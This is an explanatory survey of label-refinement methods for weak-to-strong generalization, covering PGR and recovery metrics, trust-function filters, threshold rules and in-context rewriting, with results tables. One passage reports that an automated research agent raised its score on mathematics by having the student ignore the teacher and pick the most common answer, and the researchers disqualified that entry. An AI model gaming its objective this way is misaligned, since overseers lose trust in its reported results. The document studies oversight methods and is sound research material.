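# Label Refinement by Weaker Models: Training Stronger Models Without Human-Produced Data

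## What label refinement is and how its success is scored

Label refinement is a family of methods for improving a language model's training data. A less capable model produces training targets, some of which are wrong, and the methods improve these targets before a more capable model trains on them. Researchers use label refinement for tasks where people cannot supply enough good targets themselves, because there are too many examples or the examples are too hard.

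A label is the training target for an input. It may be a class, such as "true" or "false" when the input is a question with a proposed answer, as it can be in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. It may be a written answer, such as the worked solution to a problem in GSM8K, a collection of school math exercises. It may also be a preference, which records the better of two responses to the same request. A gold label is one that researchers treat as correct and use as the reference for scoring.

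Labels enter a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A pretrained model has learned to continue text from the internet and from books, and it has picked up a great deal of knowledge on the way, but it does not reliably apply that knowledge to a given task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of inputs x, each with its label y. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, write the quantity to minimise as an average over the N examples:

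loss = (1/N) · Σ −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the label y given the input x. The term −log p is near zero when this probability is near one and grows as it falls, so each training step adjusts the model to make the labels more probable. The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, so the model is trained toward wrong labels in the same way as correct ones.

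### Why human labels might cap a model

If fine-tuning makes a model reproduce its labels, a model trained on human labels should answer as people would. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) warns that the standard techniques could therefore hold a model to human level. People are unreliable on the tasks where more capable models would be most useful. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that physicists who have a doctorate or are studying for one get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Ye and colleagues give the example of programming, where models have learned to imitate the bugs in human code.

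*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives a small but direct example. The task was to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the man had written. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and a model with gold labels got 80%. The annotators also labelled 48 pairs for use as examples in the model's prompt, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct, when guessing would get about 50%. With these labels the model scored below 80%, although it was plainly able to reach that score.

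Inaccurate labels can cap a model's accuracy, but they don't necessarily do so. The supply of human labels is also a problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) starts from the premise that direct human supervision no longer keeps pace with the volume or difficulty of what models learn from. The paper also cautions that removing people from labelling does not remove the human knowledge already embedded in pretrained models, reference answers and tools. This caution applies to any claim of training without human data.

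### Weak teachers, strong students and three operations

Label refinement replaces the human labeller with a model. A less capable model, the weak teacher, supplies or judges labels, and a more capable model, the strong student, trains on them. More capable usually means larger. Labels from the weak teacher are called weak labels, and they may be wrong. Training the student on weak labels unchanged is called weak training, and it is the natural baseline for every more elaborate method.

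The simplest approach is filtering, which removes the labels that look wrong and leaves the rest unchanged. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a small network to estimate, from the weak teacher's internal state, whether the teacher's answer is correct. The strong student plays no part in the selection. Purity, the share of kept labels that are correct, measures how well the selection worked.

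In rewriting, the strong model writes the new labels. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, put a few weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt and have it write a new answer to each remaining question. The weak labels show what kind of answer is wanted, and the strong model supplies the content. Many papers, including both by Somerstep and colleagues, use "label refinement" only for this operation.

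To replace labels, Ye and colleagues have the strong student model write an alternative to each answer in the training set. They then keep whichever of the two answers a weak judge prefers. The judge is either a small model or a person short of time.

Filtering can only select from answers the teacher was able to produce, and it may discard hard examples along with wrong ones. Rewriting can supply answers that were beyond the teacher, but it can also introduce the strong model's own mistakes. Replacement works only if a weak judge can recognise when an answer is better than one it could have written.

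### The 2023 experiment

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available to test, the researchers replaced the human supervisor with a small model and had it supervise a more capable one.

For each task, they first fine-tuned a small model on gold labels, then had it label examples it had not seen. Next, they fine-tuned a large model on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on gold labels to see how well it could do with good supervision. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

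There were three groups of tasks:

- 22 language datasets, covering ethics, common sense, inference and sentiment among other things, all converted to two-way classification with chance at 50%
- chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best first move
- the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer

To score the outcome they introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

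PGR = (student after weak training − teacher) / (student on gold labels − teacher)

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on gold labels.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On the language tasks, PGR stayed above 20% even with very weak teachers and often passed 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was near zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but for a fixed teacher it fell as the student grew. On the reward-modelling data, it was usually about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This last result is discouraging because reward modelling is the closest of the three to how developers align their models.

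Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outperform the teacher that labels its data because a large pretrained model may already represent the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In that case, the weak labels need only indicate which task is meant, and the teacher does not have to convey any new ability. They also note that a student with unlimited weak data would learn to copy its teacher, errors included, and PGR would drop to zero.

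They tried two additions to weak training. The first, an auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student back its own judgement against the teacher's:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own firm prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The firm prediction is the student's current output rounded to 0 or 1, with the cut-off set to split each batch in half. The weight α rises from zero during the first fifth of training and stops at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the student mostly follows the teacher at first and increasingly reinforces its own predictions later. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain weak training.

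The same loss can also be written with a single target that blends the weak label with the student's own prediction. In this form, it closely resembles label refinement, except that it corrects the labels during training rather than before.

The second addition is bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for the next, and so on up to the final student. On chess, with two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with plain weak training. The gains were small on the language tasks, and there were none on reward modelling. This fits the earlier pattern, since a wide gap between teacher and student did the most harm on chess.

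Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may overstate how well people could supervise stronger models. First, their students had not learned in pretraining to imitate small models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, and so may more easily copy a human supervisor's errors. Second, the students had probably seen versions of many of the tasks in human text, which makes those abilities easier to bring out than abilities that no human text displays.

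### PGR and recovery

PGR measures the student from its teacher's score. A second ratio, recovery, measures it from the score that the student had before any training on the task:

recovery = (student after weak training − untrained student) / (student on gold labels − untrained student)

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use this version, and their results show how much the choice matters. In one setting, OLMo2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, teaches OLMo2-7B, which has about seven billion. The scores are average accuracies on five multiple-choice benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge. The teacher scores 43.1%. The student scores 65.1% untrained, 69.3% after weak training and 73.8% after training on gold labels.

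The student's final accuracy is 26.2 points above its teacher's, out of a possible 30.7, which is a PGR of 85%. It is 4.2 points above the student's own starting accuracy, out of a possible 8.7, which is a recovery of 48%. Both calculations use the same final accuracy. The percentages differ mostly because the student was already 22 points ahead of its teacher before it saw any weak labels, which is enough for a PGR of 72%.

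The two measures differ more in the paper's other settings. The paper reports only recovery, so the PGR values below are calculated from its accuracies.

| Task and student | Teacher | Untrained student | After weak training | On gold labels | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 85% | 48% |
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 83% | 12% |
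| Chess, OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35% | 70% |

With the 13-billion-parameter student, weak training adds less than one point of accuracy. PGR barely reflects how small this gain is, but recovery drops to 12%. On chess, recovery is higher than PGR because the untrained student scores zero and its teacher scores higher. In general, recovery is lower than PGR when the untrained student scores above its teacher, and higher when the student scores below.

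Either ratio can fall outside the range 0 to 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers whose teachers labeled images unlike those they were trained on. In 11 of 19 types of image corruption, the student did worse than its teacher, which makes PGR negative. A ratio exceeds 1 when a student trained on weak labels outperforms the same model trained on gold labels. Both ratios also become unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. For OLMo2-7B on the knowledge benchmarks, a one-point change in accuracy changes PGR by about 3 points and recovery by more than 11.

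### Which baseline shows that weak labels helped

Somerstep and colleagues, in the transfer-learning paper, argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model given no weak supervision. Beating the teacher is not enough, since a strong model may do that unaided. If weak training had lowered OLMo2-7B from 65.1% to 60%, for example, PGR would still be a respectable 55%, even though the weak labels had only done harm. Something similar happened in their experiments with mathematics problems, where weak training often left GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse than the unaltered model.

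They also say that Burns and colleagues never made the comparison, which is true of the headline results but not quite of the whole paper. An appendix compares the chess students with untrained models of the same size, and some students with much weaker teachers do worse than the untrained models. Burns and colleagues also found that, for the largest models, a prompt with five gold-labelled examples rivalled fine-tuning on many language tasks, which suggests that the models' existing ability was easy to elicit. Both findings support the objection.

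Hase and colleagues had reached a similar view in early 2024 while studying the related question of whether models that learn from easy examples can solve hard ones. Their metric, "supervision gap recovered", uses the model's performance without supervision as its baseline because, in their experiments, strong models without supervision far outperformed weak models with it.

A more recent study shows another way for PGR to rise without any help from the teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to raise PGR for a pair of small open models. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on the same chat-preference data and had reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on mathematics, however, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem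 was usually correct, and had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries. The best legitimate method reached a PGR of 0.94 when applied to mathematics and 0.47 when applied to coding, but a leading method from the project produced no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

The untrained baseline also has a weakness, because the score depends on how the model is prompted. A pretrained model may know the answer but fail to give it in the expected form. In their work on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues found that pretrained models often did no better than chance on three benchmarks, even with a carefully optimised prompt. Yet on two of them, the models matched gold-label training after learning from labels they had generated themselves. When the untrained score is that low, recovery counts everything that fine-tuning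 brings out as a benefit of the weak labels, including familiarity with the format. This caveat applies to the zero on chess in the table above.

PGR helps in deciding whether to use the student in place of its teacher, while recovery helps in deciding whether the weak labels were worth training on. Recovery matters more for judging a refinement method, provided the untrained model was given a fair prompt.

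If a small set of gold labels exists, the strong model can be fine-tuned on it directly, without the teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares this option with training on weak labels, which neither ratio covers. Its "outperforming ratio" divides the error of the student trained on gold labels by the error of the student trained on weak labels. If the ratio is below 1, the weak labels are the worse choice, and they also require more computation.

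## Filtering out weak labels that are likely to be wrong

How much a filter helps depends on how accurate the teacher is and on how well the filter separates correct labels from wrong ones.

Suppose that a share a of the weak labels is correct, and that the filter keeps a correct label with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Correct labels that survive the filter then make up a share at of the original set, and wrong labels that survive make up (1 − a)f. Dividing the surviving correct labels by all the surviving labels gives the purity:

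purity = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

If the teacher is right half the time, a filter that keeps 90% of correct labels (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) gives a purity of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The share of wrong labels falls from 50% to 18%, but the filter also discards a tenth of the correct ones. With a poor teacher, the same filter leaves a much less pure set. If only 5% of the weak labels are correct, purity is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 0.19. To reach 0.82 with that teacher, the filter would have to keep only about 1% of wrong labels instead of 20%.

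Researchers disagree about how accurate the labels need to be. Two recent studies added wrong labels to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its answer to a problem matches the label. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, with measurable losses when 20–30% of the labels were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that noise up to 30% made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but got worse on graph problems at 50%. The acceptable level of noise therefore depends on the model and the subject.

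### Signals a filter can use

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability that the teacher assigns to its own answer. For answers of more than one token, researchers usually average the log-probability per token so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. But a model can be almost as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) used a small classifier to judge worked solutions, and keeping only those with the highest raw probability barely changed precision. Ranking them by entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs, worked better, and precision rose sharply once only the top 10% remained.

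One can also prompt the teacher to state its confidence as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In the formula, t and f are then almost equal, so purity stays close to a. Studies that compare stated confidence with token probability have reached opposite conclusions about which is the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the answer can depend on how the signal is measured, even when the model's answers are the same.

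Agreement between teachers is useful only if their mistakes differ. If two teachers each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly, independently of each other, both are right on 25% of the questions and both are wrong on another 25%. If each picks at random among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, or 8.3% of all questions. Keeping only the questions on which they agree gives a purity (the fraction of kept labels that are correct) of 0.25 / 0.333, or 0.75. If they give the same wrong answer on 87% of the questions they both miss, purity drops to 0.53, hardly better than the 0.5 from one teacher.

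In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models, so agreement between better teachers may not be a better sign that a label is correct.

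A reward model can also rank weak labels, but it adds outside help, and selection by a model much larger than the student is hardly weak supervision. In one mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a 72-billion-parameter reward model chose the training examples for a four-billion-parameter student. The student reached 23.3%, compared with 22.0% using the researchers' own filter and 22.9% using gold labels. In another, with a student twice that size, the reward model did slightly worse than the filter.

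The table shows student accuracy (%) on the five knowledge benchmarks from the previous section. The teacher is OLMo2-1B for the OLMo2 students and Qwen3-0.6B for the Qwen3 students. Every method keeps the same number of examples, and the gold-label row uses that many too.

| Selection signal | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weak training) | 69.3 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
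| Teacher's probability | 69.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Same, with five examples in the prompt | 72.0 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| Agreement of two teachers | 70.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| Reward model | 68.8 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| Neural trust function | 73.7 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| Gold labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 |

Filtering by the teacher's raw probability is no better than random selection here, but adding five worked examples to the prompt makes it a fairly good signal with almost no extra work. Filtering by agreement or with reward models helps some students and harms others. Stated confidence is not shown because Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested it only in mathematics and chess. In chess, with Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, four of five students did worse with this filter than with none.

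### Neural trust functions

The best filter in the table uses the teacher's hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that a language model computes for each token and uses to produce its next output. Earlier studies had found that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is correct, even when the model answers wrongly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, the neural trust function, to extract that information.

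The researchers first have the teacher answer questions from a labelled source dataset, and they mark each answer right or wrong against the gold label. They then train a network to predict the mark from the teacher's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the answer. The network outputs a trust score between 0 and 1. They apply it to the teacher's answers on a target dataset, which they assume has no gold labels, and train the student on the answers with the highest scores. This adds little computation because the teacher already produces the hidden states while answering.

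The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate right from wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. In tests on chess puzzles, the AUC was 0.96 when the input was the hidden state at the end of the answer, 0.77 when it was the average over all the answer's tokens, and 0.74 when it was the hidden state at the end of the question, before the teacher had answered. The AUC also rose with the amount of labelled data, from 0.76 with 100 training examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

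For knowledge questions, the trust function was trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and then used to score answers on the five target benchmarks. With the filter, recovery was 99% for OLMo2-7B and 96% for OLMo2-13B, compared with 48% and 12% without it. Of the eight students trained with the filter, five were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on gold labels, one was better and two were worse.

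These figures probably overstate how well the trust function transfers to a new benchmark. With OLMo2-1B as the teacher, AUC was at least 0.996 on ARC and OpenBookQA, but only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the high average to MMLU's size, about 100,000 training examples. But MMLU's documentation describes its large auxiliary training set as a collection of questions from other datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the trust function was trained on that set, its training data may have included many of the questions it later scored, along with information about their gold labels. OpenBookQA alone accounts for about four-fifths of the filter's average gain over weak training for OLMo2-13B. The same student's gains on SciQ and SocialIQA, 1.7 and 1.1 points, are a safer guide.

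**Mathematics.** The trust function was trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and then scored solutions to the harder problems in OMNI-MATH. The students were trained by reinforcement learning on the selected examples, whose purity was only about 70%, and tested on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a teacher that scored only 4.3% on the AIME, Qwen3-4B improved from 10.9% to 22.0%. Training on gold labels gave 22.9% and training on unfiltered weak labels gave 19.6%, so most of the improvement did not come from the filter.

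Qwen models are an awkward choice for this test because earlier work found that they can improve even with spurious rewards. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated it with Llama-3.1-8B as the student and Gemma3-1B as the teacher. On a 500-problem test from MATH, the student scored 45.8% before training. Training on the teacher's unfiltered labels lowered its score to 43.0%, and selecting labels by the teacher's probability lowered it further, to 41.3%. Selecting them with the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from gold labels. This is stronger evidence for the filter, since training on the same teacher's labels without it made the student worse.

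**Chess.** The trust function was trained and applied on separate parts of the same puzzle collection, so this experiment did not test transfer. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, students did significantly better than with gold labels in four of five cases. The OLMo2 results were less impressive. OLMo2-7B reached 41.2%, which is 4.2 points more than with weak training but well short of the 52.9% it reached with gold labels.

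The method fails when the task format changes. A trust function trained on chess scored multiple-choice answers with an AUC of 0.56, barely above guessing. A general-purpose version trained on about a million examples of ordinary next-token prediction was also unreliable. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that simple classifiers that seem to recognise a type of reasoning in hidden states may instead be recognising the format of the dataset. A trust function therefore needs gold labels for a task whose format closely resembles the target's, but not for the target task itself.

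### Why filtered labels can match gold ones

Some chess students did better on filtered weak labels than on gold labels. Purity cannot explain this, since gold labels have a purity of 1 by definition. Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer three explanations and test two of them by varying the puzzles and the labels separately. The table shows the Qwen3 students' accuracy in percent. "Trusted" puzzles are the ones the trust function selected.

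| Labels and puzzles | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, random puzzles | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Weak labels, random puzzles of matching difficulty | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Weak labels, trusted puzzles | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Gold labels, trusted puzzles | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Gold labels, unselected puzzles | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The first explanation is that the filter selects easier examples, which may be better to learn from. The trusted chess puzzles had lower difficulty ratings than a random sample. In mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, 57% of the selected problems came from the easiest band, which holds only 12% of OMNI-MATH. To test the effect of difficulty alone, the researchers drew random puzzles with the same spread of ratings as the trusted set. Training on these puzzles closed most of the gap between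 random and trusted puzzles for the smallest student in the table, and about a third of it for the 4B student. The two largest students did worse than with an ordinary random sample. Easier examples therefore help small students but cannot explain the gains of large ones.

The trust function may still recognise correct answers in large part by detecting easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted from hidden states whether a model would answer correctly. Hidden states improved AUC by about 0.15 over the model's token probabilities alone, but by only about 0.05 once the baseline also included simple features of the question. A filter that partly detects easy questions will tend to discard hard ones, even when the teacher answered them correctly.

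The second explanation is that some labels marked as wrong are better than the reference answer. The dataset accepts only one best move per puzzle. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to compare that move with the teacher's on puzzles where the filter had kept a "wrong" answer, and the engine often rated the teacher's move higher. When they substituted gold labels for the 4.7% of trusted labels that differed, all four students became slightly worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the supposedly wrong moves had been useful. But the choice of puzzles can matter more. With gold labels, the 14B student scored 3.7 points higher when trained on trusted puzzles than on unselected ones, although the 4B and 8B students scored about a point lower.

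The third explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the model during training. The trusted puzzles' gradients had more of their total strength along a few shared directions, which could make learning more stable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test this explanation with an ablation. Easier or more similar puzzles might also produce aligned gradients, so the alignment may be a result of how the puzzles were selected and not a separate cause of the gains.

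### Choosing the threshold

In the knowledge experiments, the filter kept a number of labels equal to the number the teacher got right, up to 2,000 per benchmark. Calculating that number requires gold labels for the whole target dataset, which a real user would not have. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore describe how to choose a threshold using a calibration set, a small labelled sample of the target data.

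For each candidate threshold, they take the n calibration examples that score above it and calculate r, the share of them with wrong labels. Since r may be low by luck, they add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one:

U = r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true noise rate is at most U with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule selects the lowest threshold for which U does not exceed the target noise rate.

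Suppose the target is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and 4% of the examples above the threshold have wrong labels. With n = 500, the margin is 0.055, so U = 0.095 and the threshold is acceptable. With n = 300, the margin is 0.071, so U = 0.111 and the threshold is rejected, even though the observed noise rate is the same. Below 150 examples, no threshold can pass even with no errors, because the margin alone exceeds 0.1.

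In the chess experiment, the rule gave a threshold of 0.895, using 3,000 calibration puzzles and δ = 0.1. This kept 16.1% of the pool, and the actual noise rate stayed below 10%. The formal guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the bound holds for one threshold and the researchers tried 3,000, so one may pass by chance. The usual correction divides δ by the number of attempts, but the lowest attainable U was then 0.151, so no threshold passed. Testing only 100 candidates would help, as would choosing the threshold on one half of the calibration set and checking it on the other. Even with 100 candidates, n in the example above would have to rise from 417 to 1,056 for the threshold to pass.

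Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, avoid the correction by dividing the number of wrong model labels kept by the size of the whole dataset, not by the number kept. Loosening the threshold can then only raise the error or leave it unchanged, so there is a single threshold at which it first exceeds the limit. The procedure fails only if the bound fails at that threshold, so the others need no correction. The noise rate among kept labels lacks this property, because it can fall when more labels are kept. Their method also sends uncertain examples to an expert instead of discarding them, so the dataset stays complete.

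A third rule controls the noise rate among kept labels directly, but only on average over repeated use. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's certainty about each new label with its certainty about its known mistakes in the calibration set. If the model is more certain of the new label than of nearly all those mistakes, the label is probably correct. A standard statistical procedure for testing many hypotheses together then determines how many labels to accept. On the hardest MATH problems, with a target of 5% wrong labels, 4.7% of the labels the method kept were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a competing method. On another set of MATH problems, it kept 95% of the correct labels (t in the purity formula), compared with 43% for the strongest alternative.

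All three rules require gold labels for a sample of the target data. They also limit the number of wrong labels but not the kind, so a filter can meet its target even if all the remaining errors are on one type of question.

### What a strict filter throws away

Labels that are likely to be correct may add little to training. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) kept labels that an image classifier had produced with at least 95% confidence. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of them were correct, but adding them to the training set did not consistently improve the classifier, because most belonged to images it already classified confidently.

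*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng et al., 2025) measured the same problem in mathematics. The teacher solves each problem ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. The confidence is the share of the ten attempts that give this answer, and the filter discards problems whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. The table shows student accuracy, in percent, on 500 MATH problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct teaches Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat teaches DeepSeek 67B.

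| Threshold | No filter | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 22.6 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 16.8 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 12.0 | – | 19.6 |

Labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but students improved only up to a point. When the filter required ten identical answers, the Llama student scored below its teacher's 23.8%. At that setting, the average difficulty of the remaining problems had dropped from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's five-level scale. The problems were also less varied, with the share of counting and probability problems falling from 10.8% to 4.3%. The best threshold was 70% for Llama and 30% for DeepSeek, so a setting that works for one pair of models may harm another.

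To make up for the loss, Shi and colleagues add a second stage. The student from the first stage is now better than its teacher, so they have it answer each discarded problem several times. They add its consistent answers to the first training set, which restores much of the lost difficulty and variety, and train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined data. The best Llama result rises from 34.4% to 35.2% on MATH and from 80.3% to 81.5% on GSM8K. The second filter is essential, since on GSM8K with a first threshold of 60%, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.5% with it but fell to 78.8% when they added all the student's new answers.

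The benefit of the second stage is less certain than these results make it appear, because they come from the best of many threshold settings, compared on the test problems themselves. For Llama on MATH, only 4 of the 15 two-stage combinations did better than the first stage alone, and a gain of 0.8 points is four problems out of 500. A test with DeepSeek on 5,000 problems is more convincing. The best first-stage student scored 20.0%, compared with 20.1% for gold labels, and adding the second stage raised the score to 21.3%.

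Other methods are also designed to keep the harder examples. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) accepts consistent answers immediately, has the model reconsider those with moderate disagreement, and leaves the most uncertain for later rounds. Overlap-density selection favours examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern.

### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Shi and colleagues start using the student's answers after a first round of training, while *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses them from the beginning. It selects based on whether the student can answer a question, not whether the teacher answered it correctly.

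They train the strong model to estimate P(IK), short for "the probability that I know". The model answers questions from ARC, a labelled science dataset, and learns to predict which of its answers match the gold labels. On the target task, if P(IK) is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise the weak label stays, after a small adjustment toward the labels of similar questions:

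new label = 0.9 · weak label + 0.1 · weighted average of labels in the batch

Graph smoothing adjusts each label using an average of labels across questions, with more weight on questions that have similar hidden states. This lets labels that the student is sure of influence weak labels on similar questions. Because the labels are probabilities, they can change by small amounts. The method keeps every question in the training set, so it avoids losing the hard questions that a strict filter would remove.

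With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher and Qwen-14B as the student, the method raised PGR over plain weak training from 45% to 71% on SciQ. On two reading comprehension tests, it raised PGR from 18% to 41% (BoolQ) and from 21% to 45% (CosmosQA). With the much weaker GPT-2 as the teacher, the method still performed best on all three, but PGR on BoolQ was only 15%.

Selection accounts for only part of this gain. As a control, Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict P(IK) but left all the weak labels unchanged. This alone gave a PGR of 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. Most of the improvement on SciQ and BoolQ therefore came from the additional training with ARC's gold labels, while better labels contributed more than half of the improvement on CosmosQA.

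P(IK) estimates are also less reliable on datasets the classifier was not trained on. On SciQ, AUC was 0.92 when the classifier was trained on SciQ and 0.89 when it was trained on ARC. On GSM8K, AUC was 0.69 when it was trained on GSM8K and 0.48 when it was trained on ARC. The classifier trained on ARC's science questions therefore did not separate the school math problems the student could solve from those it could not, and selecting labels by its score would have been no better than choosing at random.

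## Letting the strong model rewrite a weaker model's labels

In-context refinement has the strong model rewrite labels using weakly labelled examples in its prompt. The new labels keep very little of what the weak teacher wrote, so the teacher's mistakes matter less than in weak training, provided that the strong model can recognise the task from flawed examples.

### The method step by step

In the transfer-learning paper, Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the method with the deliberately simple task of making a strong model talk like a pirate without telling it to. They give that instruction only to the weak teacher, Falcon-7B. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answers in pirate style, with a greeting to its "hearties", but wrongly names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

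Refinement then goes as follows:

1. The weak teacher answers a set of training questions, here the first 100 in Dolly, a public collection of instructions.
2. The researchers put a few of its question-and-answer pairs into the strong model's prompt. They used five for the pirate task, three for GSM8K and two for MATH, where longer solutions would have made the prompts unwieldy.
3. They add one of the remaining questions without its weak answer, and the strong model writes a new one.
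4. They repeat this for every remaining question.
5. They fine-tune the strong model on the new answers. The instructions during this training never mention pirates.

With the examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the pirate greeting and named Paul Newman. The answer "John Wayne" was not in the prompt, which contained weak answers only to other questions.

Weak training on Falcon's answers gave worse results. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied in pirate dialect that it would come up with some, but gave none. The model answered the question properly before fine-tuning.

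The pirate persona stands in for tasks where nobody can put the goal into an instruction, although in this case it would be easier to tell the model to talk like a pirate. The persona also makes it possible to score style and factual content separately.

### Results on style and on mathematics

GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content and style, and each score is the average of ten ratings. The test questions came from 100-question versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's TruthfulQA scores after training, with content first and style second.

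| Weak teacher | In-context refinement | Bootstrapping | Auxiliary-loss proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

Bootstrapping, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the intermediate model, produced text with a convincing pirate style but poor content. The auxiliary-loss proxy mostly kept the content and lost the style. Only refinement did reasonably well on both.

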